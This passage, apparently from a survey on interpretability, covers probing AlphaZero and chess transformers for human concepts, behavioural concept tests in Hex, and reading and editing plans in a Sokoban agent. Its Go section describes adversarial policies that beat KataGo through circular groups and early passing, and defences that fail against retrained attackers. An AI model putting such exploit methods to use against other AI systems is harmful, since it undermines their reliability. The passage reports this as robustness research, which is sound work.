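The positions came from 100,000 human games in the ChessBase archive. For each numerical concept, the researchers fitted probes on 100,000 distinct positions and tested them on 30,000 others. They trained a separate probe for each combination of concept, network layer (there are 20) and checkpoint (a saved copy of the network), with many checkpoints up to a million training steps. Because the positions are the same for every checkpoint, a higher score at a later one must come from a change in the network.

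For a numerical concept, the score is

r² = 1 − (sum of squared errors of the probe) / (sum of squared differences from the concept's average)

A probe that always predicts a concept's average value has an r² of 0, and a perfect probe has an r² of 1. If the concept has a variance of 4 and the probe's mean squared error is 1, r² is 0.75. For yes/no concepts, the researchers used equal numbers of yes and no examples and rescaled accuracy so that guessing scores 0.

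The researchers ran the same probes on the raw input, on the untrained network and with random labels. With random labels, the probes scored zero everywhere. A second training run of AlphaZero, from different random weights, gave matching results.

### What, when and where

For each concept, McGrath and colleagues plot the probe's score as a surface over layer and training step, which they call a "what–when–where plot". A typical surface is flat until about 32,000 training steps. After that, the score rises over roughly the first ten layers and stays level through the rest.

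The text gives a figure for only one concept, Stockfish's total score, which reaches an r² above 0.75. The others differ mainly in the shape of their surfaces:

| Concept | Where and when a probe can read it |
|---|---|
| Stockfish's total score | r² above 0.75 after ten layers, from 64,000 steps on |
| In check; able to capture the queen | Score rises over the early layers of the trained network |
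| Mate threat | Score rises all the way through the network |
| Threats; imbalance between types of piece | Score peaks in an early layer, then drops sharply |
| Number of one's own pawns on the bishop's colour | Low score even at its best |
| Number of pieces on one side | High score everywhere, including the raw input |

The rise is gradual partly because each step of computation combines information only from neighbouring squares, so it takes several layers to connect a bishop with a queen at the far end of its diagonal. When the researchers broke the activations down into recurring patterns without using labels, they found a pattern in the first layer that marked diagonal moves of up to three squares. Longer moves appeared only in later layers.

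Mate threat concerns what the opponent could do next, so the network's activations carry information about at least one future move. This is a very modest form of the planning that researchers have studied in agents for the puzzle game Sokoban.

A low score is harder to interpret, because the concept may be absent or the probe may be too simple to find it. Suppose that 64 activations, one per square, are each high when a queen on that square is open to capture. A probe with a strong penalty on its weights might keep only the squares where this happens often and miss the rest. Stockfish's "threats" score is also difficult to interpret because it combines which threats exist with how much weight Stockfish gives each one. AlphaZero's network might detect the same threats and weigh them differently.

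The probe's largest errors support this last explanation in one case. McGrath and colleagues examined the positions where the probe's prediction of Stockfish's total score was furthest off. In all 12 where the prediction was too favourable to White, White could take Black's queen. Stockfish's evaluation can ignore a half-finished exchange because its search follows the exchange to the end. AlphaZero's search may stop halfway, so its network has to take the hanging queen into account. These errors therefore reflect a real difference between the two programs, not just noise in the probe.

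The drop in later layers may occur because the network uses the information and then discards it, or because it stores the information in a form that a linear probe cannot read. Either way, the human concepts mostly describe the first half of the network. The researchers extracted 36 unlabelled patterns from each layer, 720 in total, and most of those in the later layers remain unexplained.

*The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (2025) tracks how strongly the moves favoured at each layer of a chess network raise or lower the 93 Stockfish concepts. These preferences are fairly stable from layer 6 to layer 10, and so is the network's playing strength when it stops at those layers.

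### Which concepts go with the network's evaluation

To relate the concepts to the network's verdict on a position, McGrath and colleagues fitted a second model, which predicts v from concept values c computed directly from the board:

v ≈ tanh(w₁c₁ + w₂c₂ + … + b)

Here tanh maps any number into the range from −1 to 1. A large weight w means that v tends to rise with that concept when the other concepts stay the same.

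They first used only the differences in piece counts. After 128,000 training steps, the weights settled near the values beginners learn, with a rook worth about five pawns and a queen about nine. They then used six of Stockfish's broader terms, rescaled so that their weights were comparable. The weights for material and space were the first to differ clearly from zero, at 2,000 steps. Those for king safety, threats and mobility did so only after 8,000 steps and grew substantially only from 32,000 steps, when the probes' scores for many concepts also jumped. Imbalance never gained much weight, which fits the probing results, since a probe can read imbalance from early layers but not from the last one.

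Kramnik found a similar order by watching games between checkpoints, before seeing any of these results. The 32,000-step version won all 100 games against the 16,000-step version, which Kramnik attributed to a better grasp of material. The 64,000-step version beat the 32,000-step version by 79 wins to 1, with 20 draws, and Kramnik thought the main difference was its handling of king safety. His assessment is useful support for the probe results because he based it only on the agent's play.

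Kramnik also suspected that AlphaZero learns tactics before long-term strategy. McGrath and colleagues tested this with ten sharp openings and ten quiet ones. Between 32,000 and 64,000 training steps, AlphaZero gained 365 Elo points in the sharp openings and 343 in the quiet ones. (A lead of 100 Elo points corresponds to an expected score of about 64%.) Between 64,000 and 128,000 steps, it gained 152 and 123 points. The differences fit Kramnik's suspicion but are small, and the researchers call them circumstantial evidence.

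The concepts do not determine which move the network prefers. In the Ruy Lopez, a common opening, grandmasters consider two of Black's replies about equally good. Two training runs of AlphaZero gave one reply a probability of about 90%, and two others gave the other reply a probability nearly as high. Yet the concept plots for the two runs that the researchers probed look almost the same.

McGrath and colleagues acknowledge that the model of v, like the probes, shows correlation, not causation. The model's inputs come from the board, so it would give material a large weight even if the network relied on something else that usually goes with material. They also see no r² threshold above which a concept definitely counts as present. A parallel study of the board game Hex did test whether the agent uses its concepts.

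### Small boards and public networks

AlphaZero's network is not public, and few research groups could afford to train another. In *Reinforcement Learning in an Adaptable Chess Environment for Detecting Human-understandable Concepts*, Hammersborg and Strümke (2022) therefore trained their own agents by self-play on 4 × 5 and 6 × 6 boards. They probed for four concepts, using 500,000 positions for each.

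On the smaller board, linear probes could detect material advantage first, then a threat to the opponent's queen after about 30 of the 100 rounds of training, and a mate threat after about 50. "In check" stayed hard to detect throughout, even though the agent appears to play perfectly, with almost all its games ending in a draw, the correct result on that board. This is surprising because a player in check has very few legal moves, so a good player would seem to need the concept. Hammersborg and Strümke suspect that the unusual ratio of legal to illegal moves on such a small board is responsible.

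On the 6 × 6 board, the agent learned to represent "in check" in a form that probes could read. Probes could also read material advantage and mate threat, but they could do so even before the network was trained, probably because its design carries the input forward from layer to layer. Without the untrained network as a control, it would have looked as though the agent had learned these two concepts.

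Hammersborg and Strümke (2023), in *Information based explanation methods for deep learning agents*, repeated McGrath and colleagues' analysis at full size on Leela Chess Zero, a public program that volunteers train in the same way as AlphaZero. Their plots for eight concepts closely resembled the originals, so the findings do not depend on one company's network.

They also proposed a way to find out what information a network needs. They trained a copy of the chess network together with a mask that hides as much of the board as possible while still letting the copy predict the original's moves. The copy cannot use anything the mask hides, a guarantee that no probe provides. But the method identifies pieces and squares, not concepts, and it describes the copy rather than the original network.

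*Playing Dumb* (2026) applies the probing approach to Maia-2, a network that predicts how people of a chosen skill level would move. Its weights stay fixed while the skill setting changes, and probes test 172 yes/no concepts at each setting. In 93.6% of the positions in the paper's set of blunders, at least one concept marks something that the low-skill prediction gets wrong and the high-skill prediction gets right. However, with 172 concepts, it is not hard to find at least one that fits.

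### Concepts that people did not have

In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) looked for concepts that occur in AlphaZero's play but not in human play, then tried to teach them to grandmasters. They define a concept as a unit of knowledge, with or without a name, that corresponds to a direction v in the network's activations.

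They began with positions in which two late versions of AlphaZero, 75 Elo points apart, preferred different moves. Such positions probably involve something that AlphaZero learned late. For each one, AlphaZero's search supplies a line of play that it chose and others that it rejected. Let z⁺ₜ be the activations at step t of the chosen line and z⁻ₜ those at step t of a rejected one. The researchers look for the v that solves

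minimise |v₁| + |v₂| + …, subject to v·z⁺ₜ ≥ v·z⁻ₜ for every step t

Some minimum gap or fixed scale is also necessary, since v = 0 would otherwise meet every condition.

In an invented example with two activations, the chosen line produces (2, 5) and then (3, 5), while the rejected line produces (1, 5) and then (1, 6). The direction v = (1, 0) gives 2 and 3 for the chosen line and 1 and 1 for the rejected one, so it separates them at both steps. The minimisation leaves out the second activation because it doesn't help. A concept found this way belongs to a plan over several moves, whereas the concepts in the earlier study each describe a single position. Reversing the inequality can also find things that AlphaZero's plan avoids.

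This produces many candidates, and Schut and colleagues apply two filters. The first tests whether another agent can learn the concept. For each candidate, they collect further positions where the same v separates the good line from the bad. As the student, they choose an earlier checkpoint of AlphaZero that agrees with the final version's best move in fewer than 20% of these positions. They train the student on some of the positions and test it on the rest. This filter removed 97.6% of the candidates.

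Students trained on a concept's positions improved more than students trained on random positions from AlphaZero's games, but they also improved more on random test positions. Some of the benefit may therefore come from the selected positions being more instructive in general, and not from any particular concept.

The second filter tests for novelty. The researchers recorded the network's activations on positions from AlphaZero's games and, separately, on positions from grandmasters' games. They tried to rebuild v from the main directions in each set, and kept the concept only if AlphaZero's games always gave the smaller error, however many directions they used. This removed another 27.1%. The test covers only a sample of human games, and grandmasters may understand ideas that rarely appear in their games.

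Four grandmasters, all current or former holders of world championship titles, then took part in the teaching experiment. Each solved puzzles based on three or four concepts, studied AlphaZero's solutions, and tried new puzzles based on the same concepts. Nobody told them what the concepts were. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move.

| Grandmaster | Correct before | Correct after |
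|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |
| All four | 13 of 52 (25%) | 24 of 51 (47%) |

Scores rose for 8 of the 13 concepts, stayed the same for 3 and fell for 2. Schut and colleagues report an average gain of 0.85 puzzles per concept, with a standard error of 0.12. That error looks too small. If scores change by whole puzzles, eight gains and two losses that average 0.85 across the 13 concepts give a standard error of about 0.3 or more. The gain is still unlikely to be due to chance, but it is less certain than the reported error implies.

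It's also unclear whether the grandmasters learned the concepts or only that the answer to these puzzles is usually a strange-looking move. Schut and colleagues mention the second possibility, though they think it is less likely with such experienced players. One way to check would be to teach a grandmaster one concept and test them on another.

One concept shows how hard AlphaZero's concepts can be to put into words. In the first puzzle, the grandmaster placed a bishop on a natural square. AlphaZero first moves the bishop to a more advanced square, where it attacks a knight's surroundings and provokes a pawn move, and then retreats it to the square the grandmaster chose. The pawn move weakens Black's king, which lets White give up the queen for a knight and a bishop a few moves later. In the second puzzle, AlphaZero makes a quiet queen move that prepares to sacrifice a pawn in front of its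 own king. The researchers say it is not immediately clear what the two plans have in common. On puzzles for this concept, the grandmaster improved from 0 of 4 to 2 of 4.

### Taking away the familiar openings

In Chess960, the pieces on the back row start in a random order, subject to a few restrictions, and the other rules stay almost the same. Centre control and king safety still matter, but memorised openings are useless. Two studies from 2025 used Chess960 to test transformers, the type of network behind most language models. Unlike AlphaZero, these networks learned by imitating Stockfish's choices in positions from human games, and they play without search.

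Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess*, probed an 18-layer network of this kind for six strategic concepts. For ordinary chess, they used a standard collection of labelled positions. For Chess960, they had strong players label 240 new ones, 40 for each concept. The figures are the accuracy, in per cent, of their best-performing type of probe:

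| Concept | Ordinary chess | Chess960, probe from ordinary chess | Chess960, probe from Chess960 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advancing the a, b or c pawns | 83.3 | 76.5 | 74.2 |
| Advancing the f, g or h pawns | 84.6 | 75.8 | 68.7 |
| Centre control | 77.2 | 72.9 | 74.6 |
| Knight outposts | 83.6 | 72.4 | 72.5 |
| Open files and diagonals | 78.3 | 71.3 | 65.6 |
| Pawn play in the centre | 85.7 | 74.6 | 76.5 |

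Lomasov and colleagues describe the fall in accuracy as 10–20% and conclude that the network relies on memorised patterns. Their figures support a weaker conclusion, because the probes can still detect most of what they could with the familiar openings. Across all three types of probe, accuracy falls by 1.5 to 11.7 percentage points, and in this table it never drops below 71% for probes trained on ordinary chess.

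The last column shows that a probe fitted to ordinary chess does about as well on Chess960 as one fitted to Chess960 itself, and sometimes better. This suggests that the direction for each concept carries over, although the Chess960 probes had far fewer examples to learn from. The remaining drop in performance could have other causes. Different people labelled the two sets, and the new positions may be harder. The researchers also recorded activations for the move the network chose, so if it chooses worse moves in Chess960, its activations may reflect the wrong plan even where it represents the position well.

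Accuracy also fell with depth, from 70–85% in layers 2 to 5 to 50–65% by layer 15. Lomasov and colleagues take this as a sign of "alien" thinking in the later layers. McGrath and colleagues gave two less dramatic explanations for a similar drop. The network may no longer need the information, or it may encode it in a form that these probes cannot detect.

In *Out-of-distribution Tests Reveal Compositionality in Chess Transformers*, Mészáros, Reizinger and Huszár (2025) tested behaviour instead of activations. They trained a similar network on data that excluded every position that can arise only when a pawn reaches the last row and becomes another piece, such as one with three white queens. They then tested the network on those positions and on stranger ones, without forcing it to make legal moves.

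| Test positions | Legal moves (%) | Matches Stockfish's first choice (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary puzzles | 100 | 70.5 |
| Puzzles with extra pieces or same-coloured bishops | 99.6 | 67.7 |
| Chess960 starting positions | 96.5 | 22.7 |
| Boards with 3–15 white knights and 2–4 white rooks | 90.2 | 2.0 |

The network's ability to play legal moves generalises much better than its ability to choose good ones. The puzzles also provide a small test of a composite concept, the pin, because a player may not move a piece that is pinned to its king. The network made only four illegal moves in the 1,000 unusual puzzles, and all four moved a pinned piece. Since 342 of these puzzles contained a pinned piece, the network usually followed the rule. The strength of this evidence depends on how often moving the pinned piece would have been a strong move if it were legal, as in one of the four failures,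 where it would have given checkmate.

The low figure for Chess960 starting positions is partly an artefact, since many first moves are equally good. Mészáros and colleagues also report that 88.8% of the network's moves there are among Stockfish's top ten, which is only slightly above the 83% expected from choosing at random among the about 12 serious candidates.

Whole games are a better test. In a tournament against five weakened versions of Stockfish, the network came third of six in ordinary chess and fifth in Chess960. Against people and programs on the chess site Lichess, its ratings for the two games were almost equal, at 1550 and 1571. Mészáros and colleagues suggest that human opponents also can't use their memorised openings in Chess960, while Stockfish searches for the best move in both games. If so, the tournament is the better measure of how much weaker the network is at Chess960.

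The network also played Horde, in which White has 36 pawns and no king, and Black wins by capturing everything. It came last in this tournament, but it won 76 of its 250 games as Black, compared with 31 of 250 as White. The wins as Black don't show that the network had adapted to Black's new goal, because capturing pieces was already a good idea in ordinary chess.

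## Hex and Go: board positions that test whether a concept is used

Probes showed that AlphaZero's network carries information about mate threats and king safety, but not that it uses this information to choose moves. Lovering and colleagues tested whether an agent uses concepts in the board game Hex, with positions it can win only by playing the move a concept requires.

In Hex, two players take turns placing pieces on the six-sided cells of a rhombus-shaped board. Black tries to build a chain from the top edge to the bottom, and White from left to right. Pieces never move or leave the board, and a game can't end in a draw. Black moves first and wins with perfect play.

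Andy Jones had trained the agent in the same way as AlphaZero and released it publicly. On a 9 × 9 board, it won 92% of its games as Black against MoHex, a program that plays perfectly at this size. Black can always win, so the agent must have made a mistake in each game it lost.

The concepts are patterns of cells that Hex players teach to beginners. The simplest is the bridge, which is two pieces of one colour that don't touch but share two empty neighbouring cells. If the opponent takes one of those cells, the owner can take the other, so the pieces are effectively connected.

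Three larger patterns also connect pieces in the middle of the board, and another connects a piece to an edge. Two more concern ladders, in which one player pushes along an edge and the other has to block every step. These seven are positive concepts, which call for a move, while the other two are negative and mark moves to avoid. A dead cell can't affect the result no matter who fills it, and a captured cell is empty but effectively belongs to one player already.

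### Building a test

The following invented test for the bridge uses a 5 × 5 board. Each cell touches its neighbours in the same row and the two nearest cells in each of the rows above and below.

```
1    .   B   .   .   .
2      .   B   x   W   W
3        W   y   B   .   .
4          .   .   B   .   .
5            .   .   B   .   W
```

1. Place the pattern somewhere on the board. Here it consists of the black pieces in rows 2 and 3, with the empty cells x and y between them.
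2. Connect it to Black's edges, with one piece in row 1 and one each in rows 4 and 5.
3. Give White a chain that lacks only x and y. This takes the white piece in row 3 and the two in row 2.
4. Add stray pieces until the position could occur in a real game. Black moved first, so Black should be one piece ahead when it is White's turn. The white piece in the bottom corner makes the count right.

White now plays x and threatens to win at y. Black wins by playing y, which completes Black's own chain, and loses with any other move. With 15 empty cells left, an agent that moved at random would pass about 7% of the time.

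Lovering and colleagues built 100 such boards for each concept, and another 2,500 per concept to train and check the probes. In the probe boards without the concept, they scattered the pattern's pieces at random so that a probe could not detect the concept by counting pieces. They repeated everything on 21 checkpoints from the agent's training.

The threat from White is necessary because the agent's training rewarded winning, however many moves it took. In one position where Black had three bridges and a certain win, the agent took more moves than it needed in 49 of 100 continuations. Without a threat, these extra moves would count as failures, and pass rates did fall when the researchers left White's chain unconnected.

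### What passing and failing prove

By the end of training, the agent could use all seven positive concepts to win. Lovering and colleagues treat a pass as necessary but not sufficient evidence that the agent has the concept. They also note that in every test the opponent is about to complete a chain, so the agent might pass just by following the rule "interrupt that chain". They answer that pass rates differ somewhat between concepts, and that the agent still has to use the particular pattern to interrupt the chain.

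The second answer doesn't work for the bridge, because an agent can pass without recognising that its pieces form one. After White plays x, the agent can fill the one cell White still needs, or look one move ahead and find that y wins. The larger patterns are better evidence to the extent that the right reply comes several moves before the win. A stricter test of the bridge would use a position with no threat yet, where Black wins by forming a bridge but is one move too slow if it builds a solid chain.

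A failure on a positive test is more informative than a pass, because the agent loses a game it could have won. In tests of negative concepts, the agent plays out the rest of the game against itself and fails if it ever fills the useless cell. At the end of training, it still failed about a quarter of these tests. These failures are less informative, because a wasted move doesn't affect the result once the game is decided, so the agent could recognise dead cells and fill them anyway.

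Putting the dead cell in a position where a wasted move loses would rule out this explanation, but an agent could then pass the test just by finding the winning move. Behaviour alone may therefore not show whether it recognises dead cells. The probes offer some independent evidence, since they detect the negative concepts less well than most of the others.

### Behaviour first, then the probes

Lovering and colleagues found that the agent could act on a concept before the concept became readable in the network, the reverse of what one might expect. Pass rates began to improve about halfway through training, and probe accuracy began to improve later.

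The behavioural tests and the probes seem to give different results because the tests include the agent's search, whereas the probes examine only its network. The search passed the tests earlier in training than the network did on its own, so the network, which learns to predict the search's choices, probably learned the concepts from it.

A result about the board's geometry fits this account. The network receives the cells as a flat list, with nothing to indicate which ones touch. Lovering and colleagues compared the first-layer weights for each pair of cells and found that neighbouring cells gradually developed similar weights, but only after the agent had started to do better on the behavioural tests. The early passes therefore probably depended more on the search than on any pattern in the network. They also show that an agent can act as a concept requires while its network hardly encodes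 it.

The layer where probes detect a pattern best depends on the pattern's place on the board. It is one of the final layers if the pattern already connects to both edges, so that using it wins at once, and one of the middle layers if the pattern stands alone and can help only later. The same was true in smaller networks with two and four layers. Lovering and colleagues suggest two reasons: immediate wins depend on the whole board and so take more layers to compute, and they bear directly on the next move, which the network outputs at the end. The researchers did not test either reason or alter any activations to see whether the agent's moves changed.

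Probes detected the two ladder concepts easily but with low selectivity, perhaps because ladders run along the edges, where there are few possible arrangements.

### Circular groups in Go

The Hex tests cover shapes the researchers thought of in advance. In Go, a program trained to find any way to win produced a much harder test.

Go players take turns placing stones on the intersections of a 19 × 19 grid, and the player who controls more of the board wins. Stones of one colour connected along the lines form a group, and the empty points next to a group are its liberties. When the opponent fills the last liberty, the whole group comes off the board. A group that encloses two separate empty points, called eyes, is alive, because the opponent can't fill both at once.

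A move that leaves a group with one liberty is an atari. *Recognizing Atari and Assessing Sente* (2026), which tests language-based Go agents on such concepts, notes that a player may ignore an atari if the stones are worth less than a move elsewhere. A Go test therefore needs a group so large that losing it decides the game, so that ignoring the atari is clearly a mistake.

Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, trained an attacker against KataGo, the strongest open-source Go program, which learns by self-play. The attacker played against a fixed copy of KataGo and learned only from its own side of the games. It could query KataGo's network for the moves KataGo preferred, but had no access to the weights. The first attacker won by leading KataGo to pass too early. The researchers blocked this with a fixed rule and trained a new attacker. Its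 training used about 14% as much computing power as KataGo's.

The new attacker leads KataGo to build a ring of stones around one of the attacker's groups, then surrounds the ring from outside and captures it. In one game described on the project's website, *Adversarial policies in Go*, the encirclement began at move 74. Before move 189, KataGo could have saved the ring with simple moves and won by a huge margin.

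KataGo typically estimated its chance of winning at above 99% for most of a game, often until one move before the capture. Yet the attacker plays so poorly that it loses to amateurs. People can also learn the attack, so it doesn't depend on an exact sequence of moves that only a computer could find. RobertJasiek's forum thread, *Kellin Pelrine Beats AI*, reports that Pelrine, a strong amateur and one of the researchers, won 14 of 15 games against a top program.

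In the same thread, KataGo's creator, David Wu, describes a more controlled test. KataGo also predicts who will own each point at the end of the game, which shows how it evaluates each group. Wu edited positions one feature at a time, adding a liberty, filling an eye, or making or breaking a connection. The large errors appeared when a connection closed a group into a loop, but not when a group merely surrounded another. Three other programs Wu had tested around 2020 or 2021 made the same errors.

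KataGo judges very well whether groups with ordinary shapes are alive, but the method it uses fails on loops. Wu suggests that the network passes information about eyes and liberties from point to point along a group, but says this is unproven.

Human players also use local rules that fail on loops. In Go Magic's interview *David Wu on Building KataGo, the Limits of Go AI*, Wu gives the example that an eye is usually false, and won't keep a group alive, if the opponent holds at least two of the four points diagonal to it. In a loop, two eyes that look false can be real. This rule alone can't explain the lost games, because it makes a looped group look weaker than it is, whereas KataGo treated its rings as safe.

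### Inside the network

Wang and colleagues compared KataGo's activations for two positions that differed by a single stone, one with a closed loop and one without. The activations were fairly similar up to layer 25, but at layer 26 a few channels (sets of activations with one value per board point) differed strongly. Training on circular positions changed the same channels in a similar way.

*Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean et al., 2024) describes the programs as failing to represent circular shapes at all. The losses don't establish this, because a network could represent the loop and still evaluate it wrongly. The difference at layer 26 doesn't refute it either, because closing the loop changes KataGo's evaluation of the group, and some activations must therefore differ whether or not any of them represent the loop. A probe trained on looped and unlooped groups, with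 equal numbers of living and dead groups in each set, would better test whether the network represents loops.

### Defences

Since December 2022, KataGo's training has included games that start from circular positions. These games were at first 0.08% of self-play games. The original attacker soon stopped winning against networks trained this way. Wang and colleagues then trained the attacker further against one of these networks, and it started winning again.

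Tseng and colleagues examined later versions of this defence and tried two others. In one, they alternated for nine rounds between training an attacker and training KataGo to resist it. In the other, they replaced KataGo's convolutional network, in which each layer combines information from neighbouring points, with a vision transformer, which can relate distant points directly. Wu had suspected that the convolutional design caused the problem.

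The table shows how often circular attacks succeeded. "Visits" measures how much the defending program searches before each move.

| Defending network | Visits per move | Attacker's wins |
|---|---|---|
| KataGo, 2022, no defence | 4,096 | 97.3% |
| KataGo, 2022, no defence | 10 million | 72% |
| KataGo, May 2023, some circular positions in training | 4,096 | 47% |
| KataGo, May 2023, some circular positions in training | 100,000 | 17.5% |
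| KataGo, December 2023, more such training | 4,096 | 65% |
| KataGo, December 2023, more such training | 65,536 | 27% |
| KataGo, May 2024, more again | 65,536 | 56% |
| After nine rounds of attack and defence | 65,536 | 42% |
| Vision transformer | 65,536 | 78% |

The figures for 2022 and May 2023 come from Wang and colleagues, the 27% from *Adversarial policies in Go*, and the rest from Tseng and colleagues. The rows aren't directly comparable, because the researchers trained different attackers for different networks. For example, the figure is higher for May 2024 than for December 2023, but this may reflect a better attacker rather than a weaker KataGo.

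More search helps, but it is slow. At 10 million visits, a move takes over an hour even on a powerful home computer, and the undefended KataGo still lost 36 of 50 games.

The nine-round defence shows most clearly how little the training carried over to new attacks. The final network beat the eight earlier attackers almost every time, but the ninth attacker won 42% of its games by making the group inside the ring small. Another attacker, trained from an early starting point with less than 5% of the defender's computing power, won 81% at 512 visits, though only 4% at 4,096. People see these variations as much the same and no harder to defend against. The network learned to handle the rings it had met, but apparently did not learn a concept of circular groups that covers new ones.

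The vision transformer also lost, so convolution is probably not the only cause. Tseng and colleagues suspect self-play, because an agent that plays only copies of itself may never have to correct an error that both sides share. They also found an attack without circular groups, in which KataGo repeatedly gives away two stones and then can't recapture because the rules forbid repeating a position. The attack beat the December 2023 network in 91% of games at 512 visits, but worked less well against deeper search.

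### Where the problem stands

A network that mixes the two designs did better in 2025. In *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games*, Ju, Wu and colleagues trained it on a million human games and compared it with a purely convolutional network trained on the same games. On 24 games from the original attacker, what they call the attack probability was 24% for the mixed network and 70% for the convolutional one. This is encouraging, but the 24 games were a fixed set, and earlier defences had also held up against attacks that didn't adapt, then failed once someone trained a new attacker.

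In the Go Magic interview, Wu reports that KataGo now evaluates the vast majority of its former problem positions correctly, thanks to the added examples, but calls the underlying problem unsolved. Loops can differ in size, eyes and liberties, and can be part of a fight between several groups, so the training examples never cover every combination. Wu observes that people often grasp the idea after a few examples.

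KataGo has since moved to transformers. According to its update log, the first official release to support them came out in July 2026, the main training run began using them in late August, and the new networks are stronger and more efficient. The log contains no results on circular groups.

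## Sokoban: plans read from, and written into, an agent's activations

The Hex agent owed part of its success to a search program outside its network. The agent studied in the puzzle game Sokoban has no search program, so any looking ahead must happen inside its network. Researchers have also edited this agent's activations to make it take a different route, an experiment nobody ran on the Hex agent.

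### The game and the agent

A Sokoban level is a small grid with walls, four boxes and four targets. The agent moves up, down, left or right, and pushes a box by walking into it. It has to get every box onto a target, but it can't pull a box or push two at once. A box in a corner can't be moved again, so one wrong push can make the level unsolvable.

*Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Bush, Chung and colleagues, 2025) studies an agent called DRC ("Deep Repeated ConvLSTM"), a design that Guez and colleagues introduced in 2019. The agent is model-free, meaning it learns from reward alone and has no separate model for predicting what a move will do. Its network has three layers, each with a memory laid out like the board that holds 32 numbers for every square. Each layer updates a square's numbers mainly from those of the squares around it. The network runs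 through all three layers three times before each move. Each run is called a tick, and the memory carries over between ticks.

After 250 million steps of training, the agent solved 97.3% of new levels of the kind it had trained on. It also solved more of the harder levels when the researchers made it stand still for a few steps first. An agent that plans would benefit from this extra time, but so might one that follows a complicated set of rules of thumb.

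### Two concepts about the future

Bush and colleagues guessed that a planning agent would need to represent two things about each square:

- **Approach direction:** from which direction will the agent next enter this square?
- **Push direction:** in which direction will the agent next push a box off this square?

The possible values are up, down, left, right and never. If we draw them as arrows on the board, they show where the agent and the boxes will go.

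Unlike the chess concepts, these values depend on the agent as well as on the position. If a box can reach its target by two equally short routes, two good agents may choose different ones, and the same square then has a different value for each agent. Bush and colleagues therefore had to let the agent finish the level before they could label the earlier positions.

The researchers also tested for a simpler kind of plan, a list of the agent's next moves, by training probes to predict each move from one to ten steps ahead. Probes given a whole layer's memory did only slightly better than probes given the raw board. If the network holds a plan, it seems to store it as a map rather than a list of moves.

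### Reading the map

For the two main concepts, each probe predicted a square's value from only the 32 numbers that one layer stores for that square. With five possible values, each probe has just 160 weights, so it has little capacity to compute a route by itself. Bush and colleagues trained the probes on 3,000 episodes and tested them on 1,000 episodes from other levels. They also tried probes that used the activations for a three-by-three block of squares, and trained matching probes on the raw board as a baseline.

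Accuracy would be misleading here because "never" is the right answer for most squares. The researchers used the F1 score, which combines precision P (how many of the squares marked "up" really are "up") with recall R (how many of the real "up" squares the probe finds):

F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

For boxes that the agent will push up, the second-layer probe had a precision of 0.905 and a recall of 0.920, for an F1 of 0.913. The table shows the average F1 over the five values, calculated from the scores that Bush and colleagues report for each.

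| Concept | Squares the probe sees | Raw board | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Layer 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approach direction | 1 | 0.23 | 0.80 | 0.86 | 0.85 |
| Approach direction | 9 | 0.46 | 0.88 | 0.89 | 0.90 |
| Push direction | 1 | 0.25 | 0.87 | 0.93 | 0.87 |
| Push direction | 9 | 0.52 | 0.94 | 0.95 | 0.94 |

The single-square baseline is easy to beat, since a raw square shows only whether it holds a wall, a box, a target or the agent. More importantly, using nine squares instead of one doubles the baseline's score but adds little to the scores for the network's memory, so the network stores most of the information about a square's future at that square.

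Probes like these can also detect pushes many steps ahead. Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024), in *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, trained their own DRC agent and ran a similar probe on hard levels. It correctly predicted at least 90% of box moves 50 steps before they happened.

### How a plan grows

Because the memory changes at every tick, researchers can watch the map fill in. In this invented example, a box B has to travel along a row to a target T, and each update extends the plan by one square:

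```
Start       B  .  .  .  .  .  T
Update 1    >  .  .  .  .  >  T
Update 2    >  >  .  .  >  >  T
Update 3    >  >  >  >  >  >  T
```

One chain of arrows grows forward from the box while another grows backward from the target. They meet after three updates, whereas a chain growing from the box alone would need six.

Bush and colleagues saw this pattern in the maps they decoded. In one level, a chain grew forward from the bottom-right box until it joined another chain that led to the top-right target. Several chains could grow at once for different boxes.

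The routes on the maps also changed. In another level, the first arrows showed a box going down through a corridor to a nearby target. This route was short but impossible, because the box would have blocked the corridor and kept the agent from reaching the side it needed to push from. Within a few ticks, a longer route replaced it.

To measure the improvement, the researchers made the agent stand still for the first five steps of 1,000 episodes, which gave it 15 extra ticks. The probes' F1 scores rose over these ticks in every layer. This shows only that the map comes to match what the agent later does, and the agent could still be following a bad plan. Better evidence that the plans improve comes from levels where a hasty first move makes the level unsolvable.

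In these levels, one box and its target lie at the end of a corridor. A second target lies on the corridor's entrance square, with a second box next to it and the agent next to that box. Pushing the second box onto the second target earns a reward at once but seals the corridor. The agent needed no extra steps to solve at least half of the levels when the corridor was 2 squares long, two extra steps when it was 10, and three when it was 14. In the decoded maps for the longest corridors, the agent's route grew backward from the far end. Once the route reached the entrance, the planned first move changed, and the agent pushed the second box out of the way.

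The maps also help to explain why the agent sometimes walks in a circle at the start of a level without touching a box, although every step slightly reduces its reward. Taufeeque and colleagues found that the decoded plan was worse than usual for that point in a level when these circles began (an F1 of 51%, against 68%), and that it then improved faster than usual. When they made the agent stand still for six steps first, about three quarters of the early circles disappeared. The agent seems to circle because it has learned that moving a box too early tends to reduce its reward.

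### Writing a different plan

Bush and colleagues then tested whether the agent uses the map. They wrote "left" at a square by adding the probe's 32 weights for "left" to that square's memory.

The researchers built 200 levels in which the agent could walk to the boxes by a short or a long route, and 200 in which it could push one box to a target by a short or a long route. Each set came from 25 designs, which were reflected and rotated to give eight versions each. Without intervention, the agent took the short route. At every step, the researchers wrote "never" into the agent's activations for the squares of the short route. They also wrote one arrow at the start of the long route, and kept it there until the agent or the box had followed it. They counted an edit as successful only if the agent then solved the level by the long route. As a control, they repeated the experiment with random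 vectors of similar size.

| Route edited | Vectors | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Layer 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent's | From the probe | 94.6% | 90.1% | 98.8% |
| Agent's | Random | 33.7% | 29.8% | 27.8% |
| Box's | From the probe | 56.2% | 72.7% | 80.6% |
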